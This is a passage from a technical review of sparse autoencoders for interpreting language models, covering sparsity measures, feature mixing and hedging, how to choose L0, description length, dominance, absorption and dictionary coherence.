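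Published L0 values are averages over many inputs. An L0 of 50 could mean that 50 elements fire on every token, or that 10 fire on half the tokens and 90 on the rest. A TopK SAE uses the same number of elements for every input. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest coefficients across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more elements than others. The number can also vary in JumpReLU SAEs, where each element fires only when its coefficient would exceed that element's learned threshold.

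### The Hoyer measure and the Gini index

Other measures ask how unevenly the total is divided among the coefficients. The Hoyer measure compares L1 with L2, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. For N coefficients, it is

Hoyer = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1).

It is 1 when only one coefficient is non-zero and 0 when all are equal. The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, sorts the absolute values of the coefficients from smallest, c₍₁₎, to largest, c₍N₎:

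Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (c₍ₖ₎ / L1) × (N − k + ½) / N

It is also 0 when all the coefficients are equal. When only one is non-zero, it is 1 − 1/N, which is close to 1 for a large dictionary. The table applies all four measures to the three explanations of (3, 4).

| Explanation | L0 | L1 | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5·d₂ | 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3·d₁ + 4·d₃ | 2 | 7 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 1.5·d₁ + 2.5·d₂ + 2·d₃ | 3 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

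Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six requirements, most of them borrowed from the study of inequality. Sparsity should fall when part of a large coefficient moves to a smaller one, or when every coefficient grows by the same amount. It should rise when one coefficient becomes enormous, or when the list of coefficients gains zeros. Multiplying every coefficient by the same number or duplicating the whole list should not change it.

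Only the Gini index met all six requirements. The Hoyer measure failed only the duplication requirement, while L0 met two requirements and L1 met one. For example, changing the coefficients from (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4) makes them more equal, which lowers the Gini index from 0.47 to 0.36 but leaves L0 at 3 and L1 at 9.

L0 is often more useful than the Gini index for a large dictionary, because the Gini index barely changes when most coefficients are zero. If k of the N coefficients are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero, the Gini index is 1 − k/N. With 32,768 elements, it is 0.998 when 50 fire and 0.994 when 200 fire, even though someone has to read four times as many elements in the second case.

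### The error-against-L0 plot

To compare types of SAE, researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0. They train each type several times, with different values of k or of the penalty λ, and draw a curve through the results. Error falls as L0 rises, and researchers favor the type with the lowest curve because it has the least error at a given L0. In Gao and colleagues' plot for dictionaries of 32,768 elements, the TopK curve lay below the curve for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

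The plot rests on the assumption that, at equal L0, the dictionary with less error is better. This seems reasonable, because a dictionary that matches the network's own concepts should need few elements to describe an activation. Sparsity also helps identify the right dictionary in the uniqueness theorem by Peng and colleagues, but that theorem concerns exact reconstructions. A TopK SAE may have to describe an input with fewer elements than the input has concepts, in which case even the right dictionary cannot reconstruct the activation exactly.

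Gao and colleagues themselves warned against relying too much on the plot. An infinitely wide dictionary, like the earlier dictionary of stored activations, could score perfectly at an L0 of 1 without revealing any structure. A wider dictionary makes a low error easier to reach, so comparing errors is fair only between dictionaries with the same number of elements.

### How the correct dictionary can lose

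Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that the assumption can fail even at equal width. They built artificial activations by adding up known features at right angles to one another, and controlled how often each feature fired and which ones tended to fire together. They therefore knew the average number of features per input, the "true L0", and could construct the correct dictionary by hand.

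Their smallest model had five features in 20 dimensions. Each fired on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f₀, was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. They then trained another at an L0 of 1.8, starting it from the correct dictionary so that any damage would come from training. The element for each of the other four features picked up some of f₀ but none of the other three.

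When the researchers made the correlations negative, the four elements picked up a negative amount of f₀, and with no correlation they picked up none. Negative mixing could be common in language models, since most pairs of topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of an element for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it recovered every feature. At 5, every element was a mixture of features, and the elements for the most common features were the worst. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, though many elements were still correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a separate synthetic test in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of 128 known features with 20 active elements, but only 23.4% with 50.

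Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then tested the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 and the correct dictionary, also limited to an L0 of 5, on 100,000 new samples. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Anyone choosing between them on an error-against-L0 plot would have rejected the correct dictionary. The trained SAE also had the lower error at other L0 values below 11.

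The damage from a low L0 was hard to undo. An SAE that started training at an L0 of 20 and was gradually lowered to 11 still learned the correct features, but when training started at 2 and L0 was raised to 11, many elements remained wrong.

#### Why mixing lowers the error

Suppose there are two features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), and the SAE may use only one element per input. Only f₁ is present on 40% of inputs, so x = (1, 0). Both are present on another 40%, so x = (1, 1). The remaining 20% contain neither.

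With the correct elements, the SAE rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. For (1, 1), it has to leave out one feature, which gives a squared error of 1. The average error is therefore 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Tilting the element for f₁ towards f₂, so that it combines them in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, gives about (0.83, 0.55) after scaling to length 1. The squared error for (1, 0) rises from 0 to 0.308, but for (1, 1) it falls from 1 to 0.077. The average error is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154, less than half that of the correct dictionary.

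Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the other element fixed at f₂ in this example. If it could change too, the SAE could do even better with one element along (1, 0) and the other along (1, 1). Its error would be zero at an L0 of only 0.8, because exactly one element would fire on 80% of inputs and none on the rest. The dictionary would then have an element for the combination, like the word "sidewalktree", but none for f₂ alone.

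A more general proof covers any number of features. Suppose the SAE leaves out a feature of some input because it has reached its limit on active elements. Tilting one of the active elements slightly towards the missing feature reduces the error on that input in proportion to the tilt, and adds error proportional to the square of the tilt on inputs that don't need the correction. For a tilt of 0.01, the error in the example falls by about 0.02 on (1, 1) and rises by only 0.0001 on (1, 0). A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the overall error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

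However, the proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. It predicts positive mixing whenever two features occur together on inputs that exceed the limit, even if the features are uncorrelated. But the five-feature model showed no mixing without correlation and negative mixing with negative correlation. The difference probably comes from the offset b, which the proof omits. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so an element needs to correct only for departures from that average, and those departures follow the correlation between the features.

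Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, derive a simple rule for how much a correct dictionary has to pay. Assume that all features are at right angles and have strength 1 when present. If every element stands for exactly one feature, then

L0 + mean squared error = average number of features per input.

When each firing element supplies one feature, it lowers the squared error by 1, so L0 and the error add up to the average number of features per input. In the two-feature example, that average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2, and the correct dictionary has an L0 of 0.8 and an error of 0.4. With the tilted element, the total is 0.954. Mixed elements can lower the total because each one supplies parts of several features at once, and they lower it most when those features often occur together.

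#### Too few elements in the dictionary

Mixing also happens when the dictionary is too small to give every feature its own element. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this effect in *Feature Hedging* (2025). The SAE "hedges" by reconstructing several features imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

They trained SAEs with a single element on data with two features. When the features fired independently, the element matched one of them exactly. The offset b included the other feature at a strength of 0.2, the fraction of inputs on which that feature fired. This supports the idea that the offset removes the average, so that only correlation between the features causes the element to mix them.

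When one feature could fire only alongside the other, the SAE's single element included both, with the dependent feature about a quarter as strong. A larger L1 penalty didn't help, because including the dependent feature didn't make the element fire on more inputs. It also didn't help when the features were negatively correlated. When they were positively correlated but could each fire alone, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing. Giving the SAE two elements solved the problem for correlated features, but a feature that depends entirely on another then causes a different fault, called absorption.

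To look for hedging in real networks, Chanin and colleagues added 64 elements to trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and continued training. If an old element had contained part of a feature that now had its own element, the old element should lose that part. They measured how far the old elements shifted along the new elements' directions and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions. They also continued training a copy without the extra elements, to account for changes that would have happened anyway. Hedging fell sharply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 elements, but it never reached zero.

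Very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a small dictionary did. This smaller effect is weak evidence against the later warning about L0, because the test detects only the mixing that the 64 new elements can relieve. When L0 is too low, features can mix even though each already has its own element, and the test could miss that.

### Using overlap between elements to find the right L0

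If many elements contain a little of the same feature, they point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to look for the right L0 without knowing the true features. They average the absolute cosine similarity over every pair of elements in the dictionary:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

This measure takes the average similarity between elements, whereas coherence takes the largest. Suppose two elements of length 1 have perpendicular main features, and each also contains 0.3 of a third feature perpendicular to both. Their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, compared with a typical 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Because mixing in a shared feature raises similarity in this way, a researcher can train SAEs at several L0 values and look for the one with the lowest average similarity.

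In the 50-feature model, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The same was true for JumpReLU SAEs. Their L0 also tended to settle near 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties, so reaching the right L0 depended only partly on the choice of penalty.

For the test on real networks, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 elements on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They compared the overlap with scores on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a classifier can recognise a known concept from a few dictionary elements.

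The Llama curve had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma, the overlap rose sharply when L0 was too low but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values. In both models, the bend just before the overlap rose sharply with decreasing L0 was at an L0 of about 200, where sparse probing also worked best. At layer 12 of Gemma, the overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250–300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

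Most of the public SAEs the researchers checked had an L0 below 100. If the estimate for Gemma is right, many published dictionaries for such models are too sparse, and their elements mix concepts. But 200 elements per token are much harder to read than 50. Sparsity is meant to keep explanations short and to help find the right concepts, and these aims may require different values of L0.

### Does a real network have one true L0?

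The features in the main experiments were all at right angles, whereas real features overlap because of superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the tests with overlapping features. When they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, the overlap between elements was still roughly lowest at the true L0. The five-feature model showed the same mixing, although they had to use an SAE trained at an L0 of 1.9 because the one trained at 1.8 was too badly damaged to analyse. The effect therefore doesn't depend on features being perpendicular. All these tests still rely on the assumption that activations are sums of directions.

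The idea of a single true L0 is harder to defend, partly because the best L0 depends on the size of the dictionary. For SAEs with only 25 elements trained on the 50-feature data, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features active in each input. The overlap was also lowest at that L0, but the elements were still mixtures of features because of hedging. No real dictionary is known to contain every feature, so the L0 of 200 for Gemma applies at most to dictionaries of that size, trained in that way.

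A dictionary's L0 can be too low for some elements and too high for others. At layer 12 of Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how far activations extended along each element. Most of these measurements were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of very large ones also appeared. They suspect that some elements had improved while others had become worse. BatchTopK applies one threshold to all elements, whereas JumpReLU can adjust the threshold for each element, which might explain why JumpReLU SAEs did better at high L0.

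The best L0 also differs between other measures of quality. Gao and colleagues used 61 classification tasks to search GPT-2 dictionaries for elements that matched known concepts. Raising L0 first improved the matches and then worsened them, but it also made the elements harder to explain with short patterns of tokens. Sparse probing measures how useful elements are as classifiers, so its agreement with the overlap measure at an L0 of 200 is not direct evidence that the elements are the true features.

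Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the overlap measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially ones that are too low. It could be most useful for networks trained on biological or chemical data, where researchers may have no labelled concepts for a probing test.

### Counting the bits in an explanation

L0 counts every active element equally, however large the dictionary is. But it takes more bits to identify one element out of a million than one out of a hundred. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) therefore measures sparsity by description length, the number of bits needed to send the explanation to someone who already has the dictionary.

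For each element that fires, the message must say which one it is and how large its coefficient is. Choosing one of m elements takes log₂ m bits. If each coefficient takes B bits, the total is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m).

With 32,768 elements, log₂ m is 15, so a firing element with a 7-bit coefficient takes 22 bits. With 1,048,576 elements, log₂ m is 20 and it takes 27 bits. Every doubling of the dictionary adds one bit per firing element. If the smaller dictionary uses 50 elements per input, it needs 1,100 bits. The larger one needs fewer bits only if it uses at most 40 elements, since 41 would take 1,107 bits.

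Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 elements and an L0 of 65. It needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate element for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Its L0 would be 1, but naming the element would take about 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. With either figure, the SAE needs fewer bits than both extremes.

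This comparison favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives are exact. To choose between SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum error and pick the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet it. This limit prevents a dense dictionary from winning just because its error is low, as sometimes happened with Bricken and colleagues' information measure.

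An experiment on images of handwritten digits compared the description lengths of SAEs with the same error but different widths and L0 values. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits. Very wide ones with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits from the training set, and L0 alone would have favoured these. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose elements looked like pen strokes that many digits could share.

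Comparing dictionaries by description length requires them to have equal error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this method therefore can't choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because changing L0 changes the error. It can only compare combinations of size and L0, and researchers have to train an SAE for each combination.

Description length can discourage unnecessary elements, but it doesn't always keep concepts separate. Suppose concepts A and B are each present on 20% of inputs. A dictionary could have one element for each, or three elements: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. The three-element version always has a lower L0, because it needs only one element when both concepts are present. To count the bits, Ayonrinde and colleagues use the entropy of each element, the average number of bits needed to say whether it fires:

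H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If A and B are independent, both are present on 4% of inputs. The separate elements have an L0 of 0.40 and need 2 × H(0.20) = 1.44 bits. The three-element version has a lower L0 of 0.36 but needs 2 × H(0.16) + H(0.04) = 1.51 bits, so keeping A and B separate gives the shorter description. If both are present on 16% of inputs, the three-element version needs only 2 × H(0.04) + H(0.16) = 1.12 bits, so adding an element for the combination gives the shorter description, even if the network represents A and B separately.

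## Dominance: whether one element explains each input

Dominance is the share of an input's explanation that comes from its largest coefficient. L0 does not measure this because it counts the elements that fire, whatever the size of their coefficients. Suppose one input has one coefficient of 10 and 49 of 0.2, while another has fifty equal coefficients. L0 is 50 for both, but a single label conveys almost everything in the first explanation, while the second needs all fifty.

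### Measuring dominance

Squaring the coefficients and dividing by their total gives each element a share:

pⱼ = cⱼ² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₘ²)

Three numbers can then summarise the shares for one input:

- largest share = max pⱼ
- entropy = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ
- participation ratio = 1 / Σ pⱼ²

Unlike the largest share, entropy and the participation ratio depend on how the rest is divided among the other elements. If k elements have equal shares, the entropy is log₂ k bits and the participation ratio is k, so the participation ratio is an effective number of elements. For 3·d₁ + 4·d₃, the shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64, and the participation ratio is 1/(0.36² + 0.64²) = 1.85.

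| Explanation | L0 | Largest share | Entropy (bits) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5·d₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3·d₁ + 4·d₃ | 2 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 1.85 |
| One coefficient of 10, 49 of 0.2 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Fifty equal coefficients | 50 | 0.02 | 5.64 | 50 |

Shares can also be computed from absolute values instead of squares. For 3·d₁ + 4·d₃, the largest share then becomes 4/7 = 0.57 and the participation ratio becomes 49/25 = 1.96. This participation ratio is the square of L1/L2, the ratio used in the Hoyer measure.

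All these measures ignore whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Rebuilding (3, 4) as 4·d₃ has a dominance of 1 but misses 36% of the squared length, so a dominance score means little without the reconstruction error.

#### When elements overlap

The squared coefficients add up to the squared length of the weighted sum only if the elements are at right angles. In general,

‖Σ cⱼdⱼ‖² = Σ cⱼ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ),

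where the last sum runs over all pairs of different elements. For 3·d₁ + 4·d₃ the dot product is zero, and 9 + 16 gives the full 25. For 1.5·d₁ + 2.5·d₂ + 2·d₃, which rebuilds the same activation, the squares add up to only 12.5. The other 12.5 comes from the overlap of d₂ with d₁ and d₃, and no single element owns it. Elements that partly cancel have the opposite effect. The two tiles (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), each with a coefficient of 10, have squares that add up to 200, but their sum (5.6, 0) has a squared length of only about 31.

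One fix is to credit each element with cⱼ(dⱼ · x̂)/‖x̂‖², taking the offset as zero. These credits always add up to 1, but individual credits can be negative or exceed 1. For example, if the elements (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) have coefficients of 1 and 2, their credits are −33% and 133%. Overlap between elements can affect the credits even in a large dictionary, where most pairs overlap very little, because fifty active elements form 1,225 pairs and elements for related concepts tend to overlap more than most.

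#### One element per input, or one token per element

An element that dominates an input is different from one that responds almost entirely to a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* For each element, they took the 20 tokens that activated it most strongly and computed a gap ratio, (v₁ − v₂)/v₁, where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations. Activations of 10 and 6, for example, give a gap ratio of 0.4. They also measured lexical purity, the fraction of the 20 tokens that are the most frequent word. An element qualified as "single-token" if its gap ratio was at least 0.3, its purity was at least 0.6 and its top token was a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 elements qualified, 91% of them in layer 0.

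Neither kind of dominance implies the other. An element could fire only on "short" and still supply a small part of the activation for "short". An element for English text could have the largest coefficient on thousands of different tokens.

### Why researchers might want one dominant element

Dominance makes explanations short. If one element has 98% of the squared total, a reader can look at its label and ignore the rest. Dominance should also make labels more reliable. Researchers usually label an element by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. If dozens of other elements also matter on those inputs, they may credit the element with something that another one represents.

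Dominance is highest in hard clustering, such as k-means. Each input uses one centre, so the largest share and the participation ratio are always 1. Clustering is therefore a useful baseline. If k-means with the same number of centres reconstructs activations as well as the dictionary does, combining elements has not improved reconstruction.

In the earlier example of ten countries and ten kinds of text, suppose all hundred combinations are equally common, and each activation is the sum of a country direction and a text direction, with all directions of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The variance is then 1.8. A dictionary with one element per country and one per kind of text has twenty elements and no error, and two elements contribute equally to each input's squared total. With twenty clusters, k-means could split each country into two groups of five kinds of text. Its squared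 error would be 0.8, or 44% of the variance, but it would score higher on dominance because it uses only one element for each input.

If the data instead consisted of twenty separate categories that never combined, k-means with twenty centres would reconstruct everything, and a largest share near 1 would be correct. K-means can't scale its centres, so a TopK SAE with k = 1 is a fairer comparison when the same concept occurs at different strengths.

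### The limit of one active element

The infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about has perfect dominance as well as perfect reconstruction. Its elements cover all directions so densely that each activation lies almost exactly along one of them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which runs eight tests on more than 200 SAEs, makes the same point against judging dictionaries by error and sparsity alone.

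By the cosine formula, one element at its best scale leaves 1 − cos² of the squared length unexplained, so an error of at most 1% requires an element within about 5.7 degrees of every activation. In two dimensions, 32 evenly spaced elements are enough. In d dimensions, comparing areas on the sphere shows that at least 2 × 10^(d−1) are necessary, which is more than 10^4095 for a layer with 4,096 numbers. No real dictionary is nearly that large, but the earlier dictionary of stored activations doesn't need to be, because it covers only its own sample.

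Smaller dictionaries can raise dominance in the same way by storing common combinations. The headline about Djokovic and Nadal involves several concepts. If five were present at equal strength and at right angles, an explanation with a separate element for each would have a largest share of 0.2 and a participation ratio of 5. A largest share of 0.9 would mean that one element had merged several concepts, or that the reconstruction had dropped most of them.

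### How a stable cue crowds out varied content

Sparsity can drop the varied part of an activation even when the dictionary is perfect. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* derives this from a simple model of text in which a language model reasons step by step:

h = a·v + b·g

The fixed unit vector v represents a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The random vector g represents everything that differs between pieces of reasoning. It has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over n directions perpendicular to v and to one another. The dictionary has one element for v and one for each of the n directions, so without a penalty it would reconstruct h exactly.

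Shrinkage takes λ/2 from the cue only once. The varied part consists of n amounts with a typical size of b/√n, and as n grows, more of them fall below λ/2, the cut-off at which they become zero. The average squared strength that survives from the varied part is at most

b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

Here u is the cut-off divided by the typical size of one varied amount. Because u² is proportional to n, the bound falls exponentially with the number of directions.

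Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue and the varied part then each make up half of the average squared length of h, and the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.9. The table gives exact values for this case, which are lower than the bound.

| Directions in the varied part | Varied part that survives | Cue's share of the squared coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 15% | 0.84 |
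| 400 | 1.2% | 0.99 |
| 900 | 0.04% | over 0.99 |

With 400 directions, the cue seems to explain nearly all of the input, although it supplies half of it. Reconstruction error would reveal this, because about 47% of the squared length of h is missing from the reconstruction.

The same work tested elements that fired more on reasoning text than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of these elements became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. This fits the model but doesn't confirm its mechanism, because comparing two kinds of text could pick out word detectors whether or not sparsity had suppressed anything else.

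Massive activations are a simpler case. An element aligned with the huge component would have nearly all of the squared total on every token with that component, whatever the token means.

### Absorption

High dominance can also hide a mistake that leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered it in *A is for Absorption* while looking for elements that represent the first letter of a word. In the running example, let d₁ stand for "starts with S" and d₃ for whatever is specific to the word "short", and let the activation for "short" be 3·d₁ + 4·d₃ = (3, 4). Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can replace d₃ with d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which contains both, and rebuild the activation as 5·d₂. L0 falls from 2 to 1, L1 falls from 7 to 5, and the reconstruction is still exact. The element d₁ still fires on other words that start with S, but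 no longer on "short".

This is called absorption. A specific element's direction comes to include that of a general element, and the general element then stops firing on inputs where the specific one fires. Dominance rises from 0.64 to 1, so the change counts as an improvement on this check.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that both L1 and TopK training favour absorption. If the general concept has strength z₁ and the specific one z₂, the L1 penalty is z₁ + z₂ for two separate elements and √(z₁² + z₂²) for one combined element, which is always less. Under TopK, combining the two lets the SAE use another element to reduce error elsewhere.

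Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. One was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an L1-penalised SAE with four elements recovered them exactly. They then made one rare feature occur only alongside the common one. The common feature's element stopped firing whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's element became a sum of the two features. The other two elements stayed correct.

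The general element doesn't always stop firing completely. When the common feature's strength varied, its element still fired at 0.22 on an input where both features had strength 1, because a single combined element can't adjust the two amounts separately. When the common feature's strength was 0.75, its element didn't fire. Weaker absorption also occurred when the rare feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy.

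#### "Short" in a real language model

Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise each letter from the activation, then looked for matching elements in the Gemma Scope SAEs. In one layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, one element seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. The element fired on nearly all the S-words in a sample prompt but not on "short", where an element for variants of "short" fired instead.

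The "short" element had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main element's. But its coefficient on "short" was about five times the main element's usual one, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other element did. Removing everything in the element except its S component had almost no effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from an element that anyone reading its examples would have labelled "short".

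Reading the main element's strongest examples wouldn't reveal the fault either, because they all start with S and the missing words don't appear among them. A researcher who used such an element to detect bias or deception could miss cases without knowing it.

#### How often it happens

To measure the absorption rate, Chanin and colleagues:

1. Found the main element or elements for each letter, allowing for cases where several share the job (feature splitting).
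2. Selected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main elements were silent.
3. Counted absorption if one other element pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and affected the model's answer by far more than any other.
4. Divided the count by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and the rate rose with wider dictionaries and lower L0. The method probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where the main element fires weakly or several elements absorb the concept together. The method also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

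Karvonen and colleagues changed the measure to cover those cases. For each token, they add up how much of the probe's direction comes from the main elements and how much comes from others. If the main elements supply 1 unit and the others supply 3, the absorption score is 0.75. Their settings count every other element with a positive contribution, so the score can include small overlaps unrelated to absorption. Scores from this version are not comparable with scores from the original.

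### Training against absorption

A Matryoshka SAE learns several dictionaries nested inside one another, and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself. In one configuration, the smallest dictionary contains the first 1/32 of the elements. It can't use a specific element for "short" that lies outside it, so a "starts with S" element inside it has to fire on every S-word, including "short".

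*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. Explained variance was two percentage points lower, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsened with dictionary size in every other type of SAE they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries also use Matryoshka training. This training may bring back a different fault, however, because the inner dictionaries are small and small dictionaries tend to hedge.

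Jin and colleagues add a penalty computed across a batch of inputs. Suppose four inputs contain only a general concept and a fifth contains both the general concept and a specific one, all at strength 1. The L1 total is 6 with separate elements and 4 + √2 = 5.41 with absorption, so minimising L1 leads to absorption. Their penalty instead takes the square root of each element's summed squares across the batch and adds the results. This gives √5 + 1 = 3.24 for separate elements and √4 + √2 = 3.41 for absorption, so absorption now has the higher penalty. To avoid merging unrelated concepts, they apply the penalty only to each element and its nearest neighbour, and increase it with the pair's cosine similarity.

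On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained with this penalty showed less absorption than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs and reconstructed activations about as well. They also showed less absorption than OrtSAE, a simpler method that directly discourages similar elements. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption, but their reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more. The proof that the penalty works depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs checked.

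### When the general element replaces the specific ones

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a general element such as "fruit" replaces "apple", "banana" and "pear". In their model, each specific concept is the general direction plus a distinct part of length α, and k of them are present at once. With a charge of λ for every active element, coding each one separately costs λk and leaves no error. Using only the general element costs λ plus an error of α²k. The general element is cheaper when

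λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.33 for four. A strong enough penalty therefore produces a single dominant element by discarding what distinguishes the concepts. On artificial data, the threshold was within 15% of the observed switch in all 30 settings, but this check compared the two losses directly, without training. In a harder test, trained TopK SAEs switched within one active element of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

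### Mutually exclusive categories

Dominance is informative when exactly one of a set of descriptions can be true. The clearest case is which word a token is. Cho and colleagues found that the single-token elements in GPT-2 almost never fire together. For a typical pair, both fire on less than 0.1% of the inputs where at least one does.

Even then, the shares need to be computed within the relevant group of elements. In the example with countries and kinds of text, the largest share across the whole dictionary is 0.5, which is correct because each input has two properties. Among the ten country elements alone, it should be 1. A lower value there would suggest that two elements mix countries or duplicate one another.

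When an input can combine several concepts, such as a text's language, topic and tone, there is no reason to prefer that one element dominate. A high share for one element is then a reason to check whether it merges several concepts or whether the dictionary misses some of the content.

Measuring dominance within a group can also reveal absorption that doesn't show up in the whole-dictionary score. Every English word has exactly one first letter, so one of the 26 letter elements should fire on each word. If an element for the word "short" has absorbed the first-letter feature, none of the 26 fires on that word and the group has no largest share, even though dominance over the whole dictionary has gone up.

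## Distinct meanings: whether elements stand for different things

In the absorption example, "starts with S" and "short" have separate elements, but the element for "short" also partly represents "starts with S", so their meanings overlap. At the extreme, many elements stand for the same thing, as in the dictionary that stores thousands of activations for "Canada".

Two elements can differ in their directions, in the inputs on which they fire, or in what a reader takes them to mean. Directions are the easiest to compare because this requires only the dictionary. Comparing firing patterns requires a sample of inputs, and comparing meanings requires a person or a language model to read those inputs. Researchers often draw conclusions about meanings from directions, but two elements can differ in one without differing in the other.

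### Overlap between directions

For elements of length 1, cosine similarity is simply the dot product. The coherence of a dictionary, written μ, is the largest absolute similarity between two different elements:

μ = max |dᵢ · dⱼ| over all i ≠ j

The elements d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1) have pairwise similarities of 0.6, 0 and 0.8, so their coherence μ is 0.8. Coherence depends only on the most similar pair, so one pair of near-copies among 32,768 elements brings it close to 1. The average similarity, which can help in choosing L0, depends on every pair.

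Coherence matters because it limits how ambiguous an explanation can be. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, proved that an exact explanation is the only sparsest one if it uses fewer than

(1 + 1/μ) / 2

elements. To see why, suppose that some elements, each multiplied by a non-zero amount, add up to zero. Take the element with the largest amount and rescale everything so that this amount is 1. The others have to cancel it. Each has an amount of at most 1 and overlaps it by at most μ, so it takes at least 1/μ of them, which makes at least 1 + 1/μ elements in all. Now suppose that two different explanations rebuild the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, so together they must use at least 1 + 1/μ elements. If one of them uses fewer than half that number, the other has to use more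 than half.

With μ = 0.8, the limit is (1 + 1.25)/2 = 1.125, so the guarantee covers only explanations with one element. It applies to 5·d₂ as an explanation of (3, 4), but not to 3·d₁ + 4·d₃, which has a sparser alternative. With μ = 0.2, the limit is 3, so the guarantee covers explanations with at most two elements.

Working SAEs use tens of elements per input. To cover 50, coherence would have to be below 1/99, or about 0.010. No dictionary of 32,768 elements in 4,096 dimensions can reach that. The survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives a lower limit, the Welch bound, on the coherence of m elements in n dimensions:

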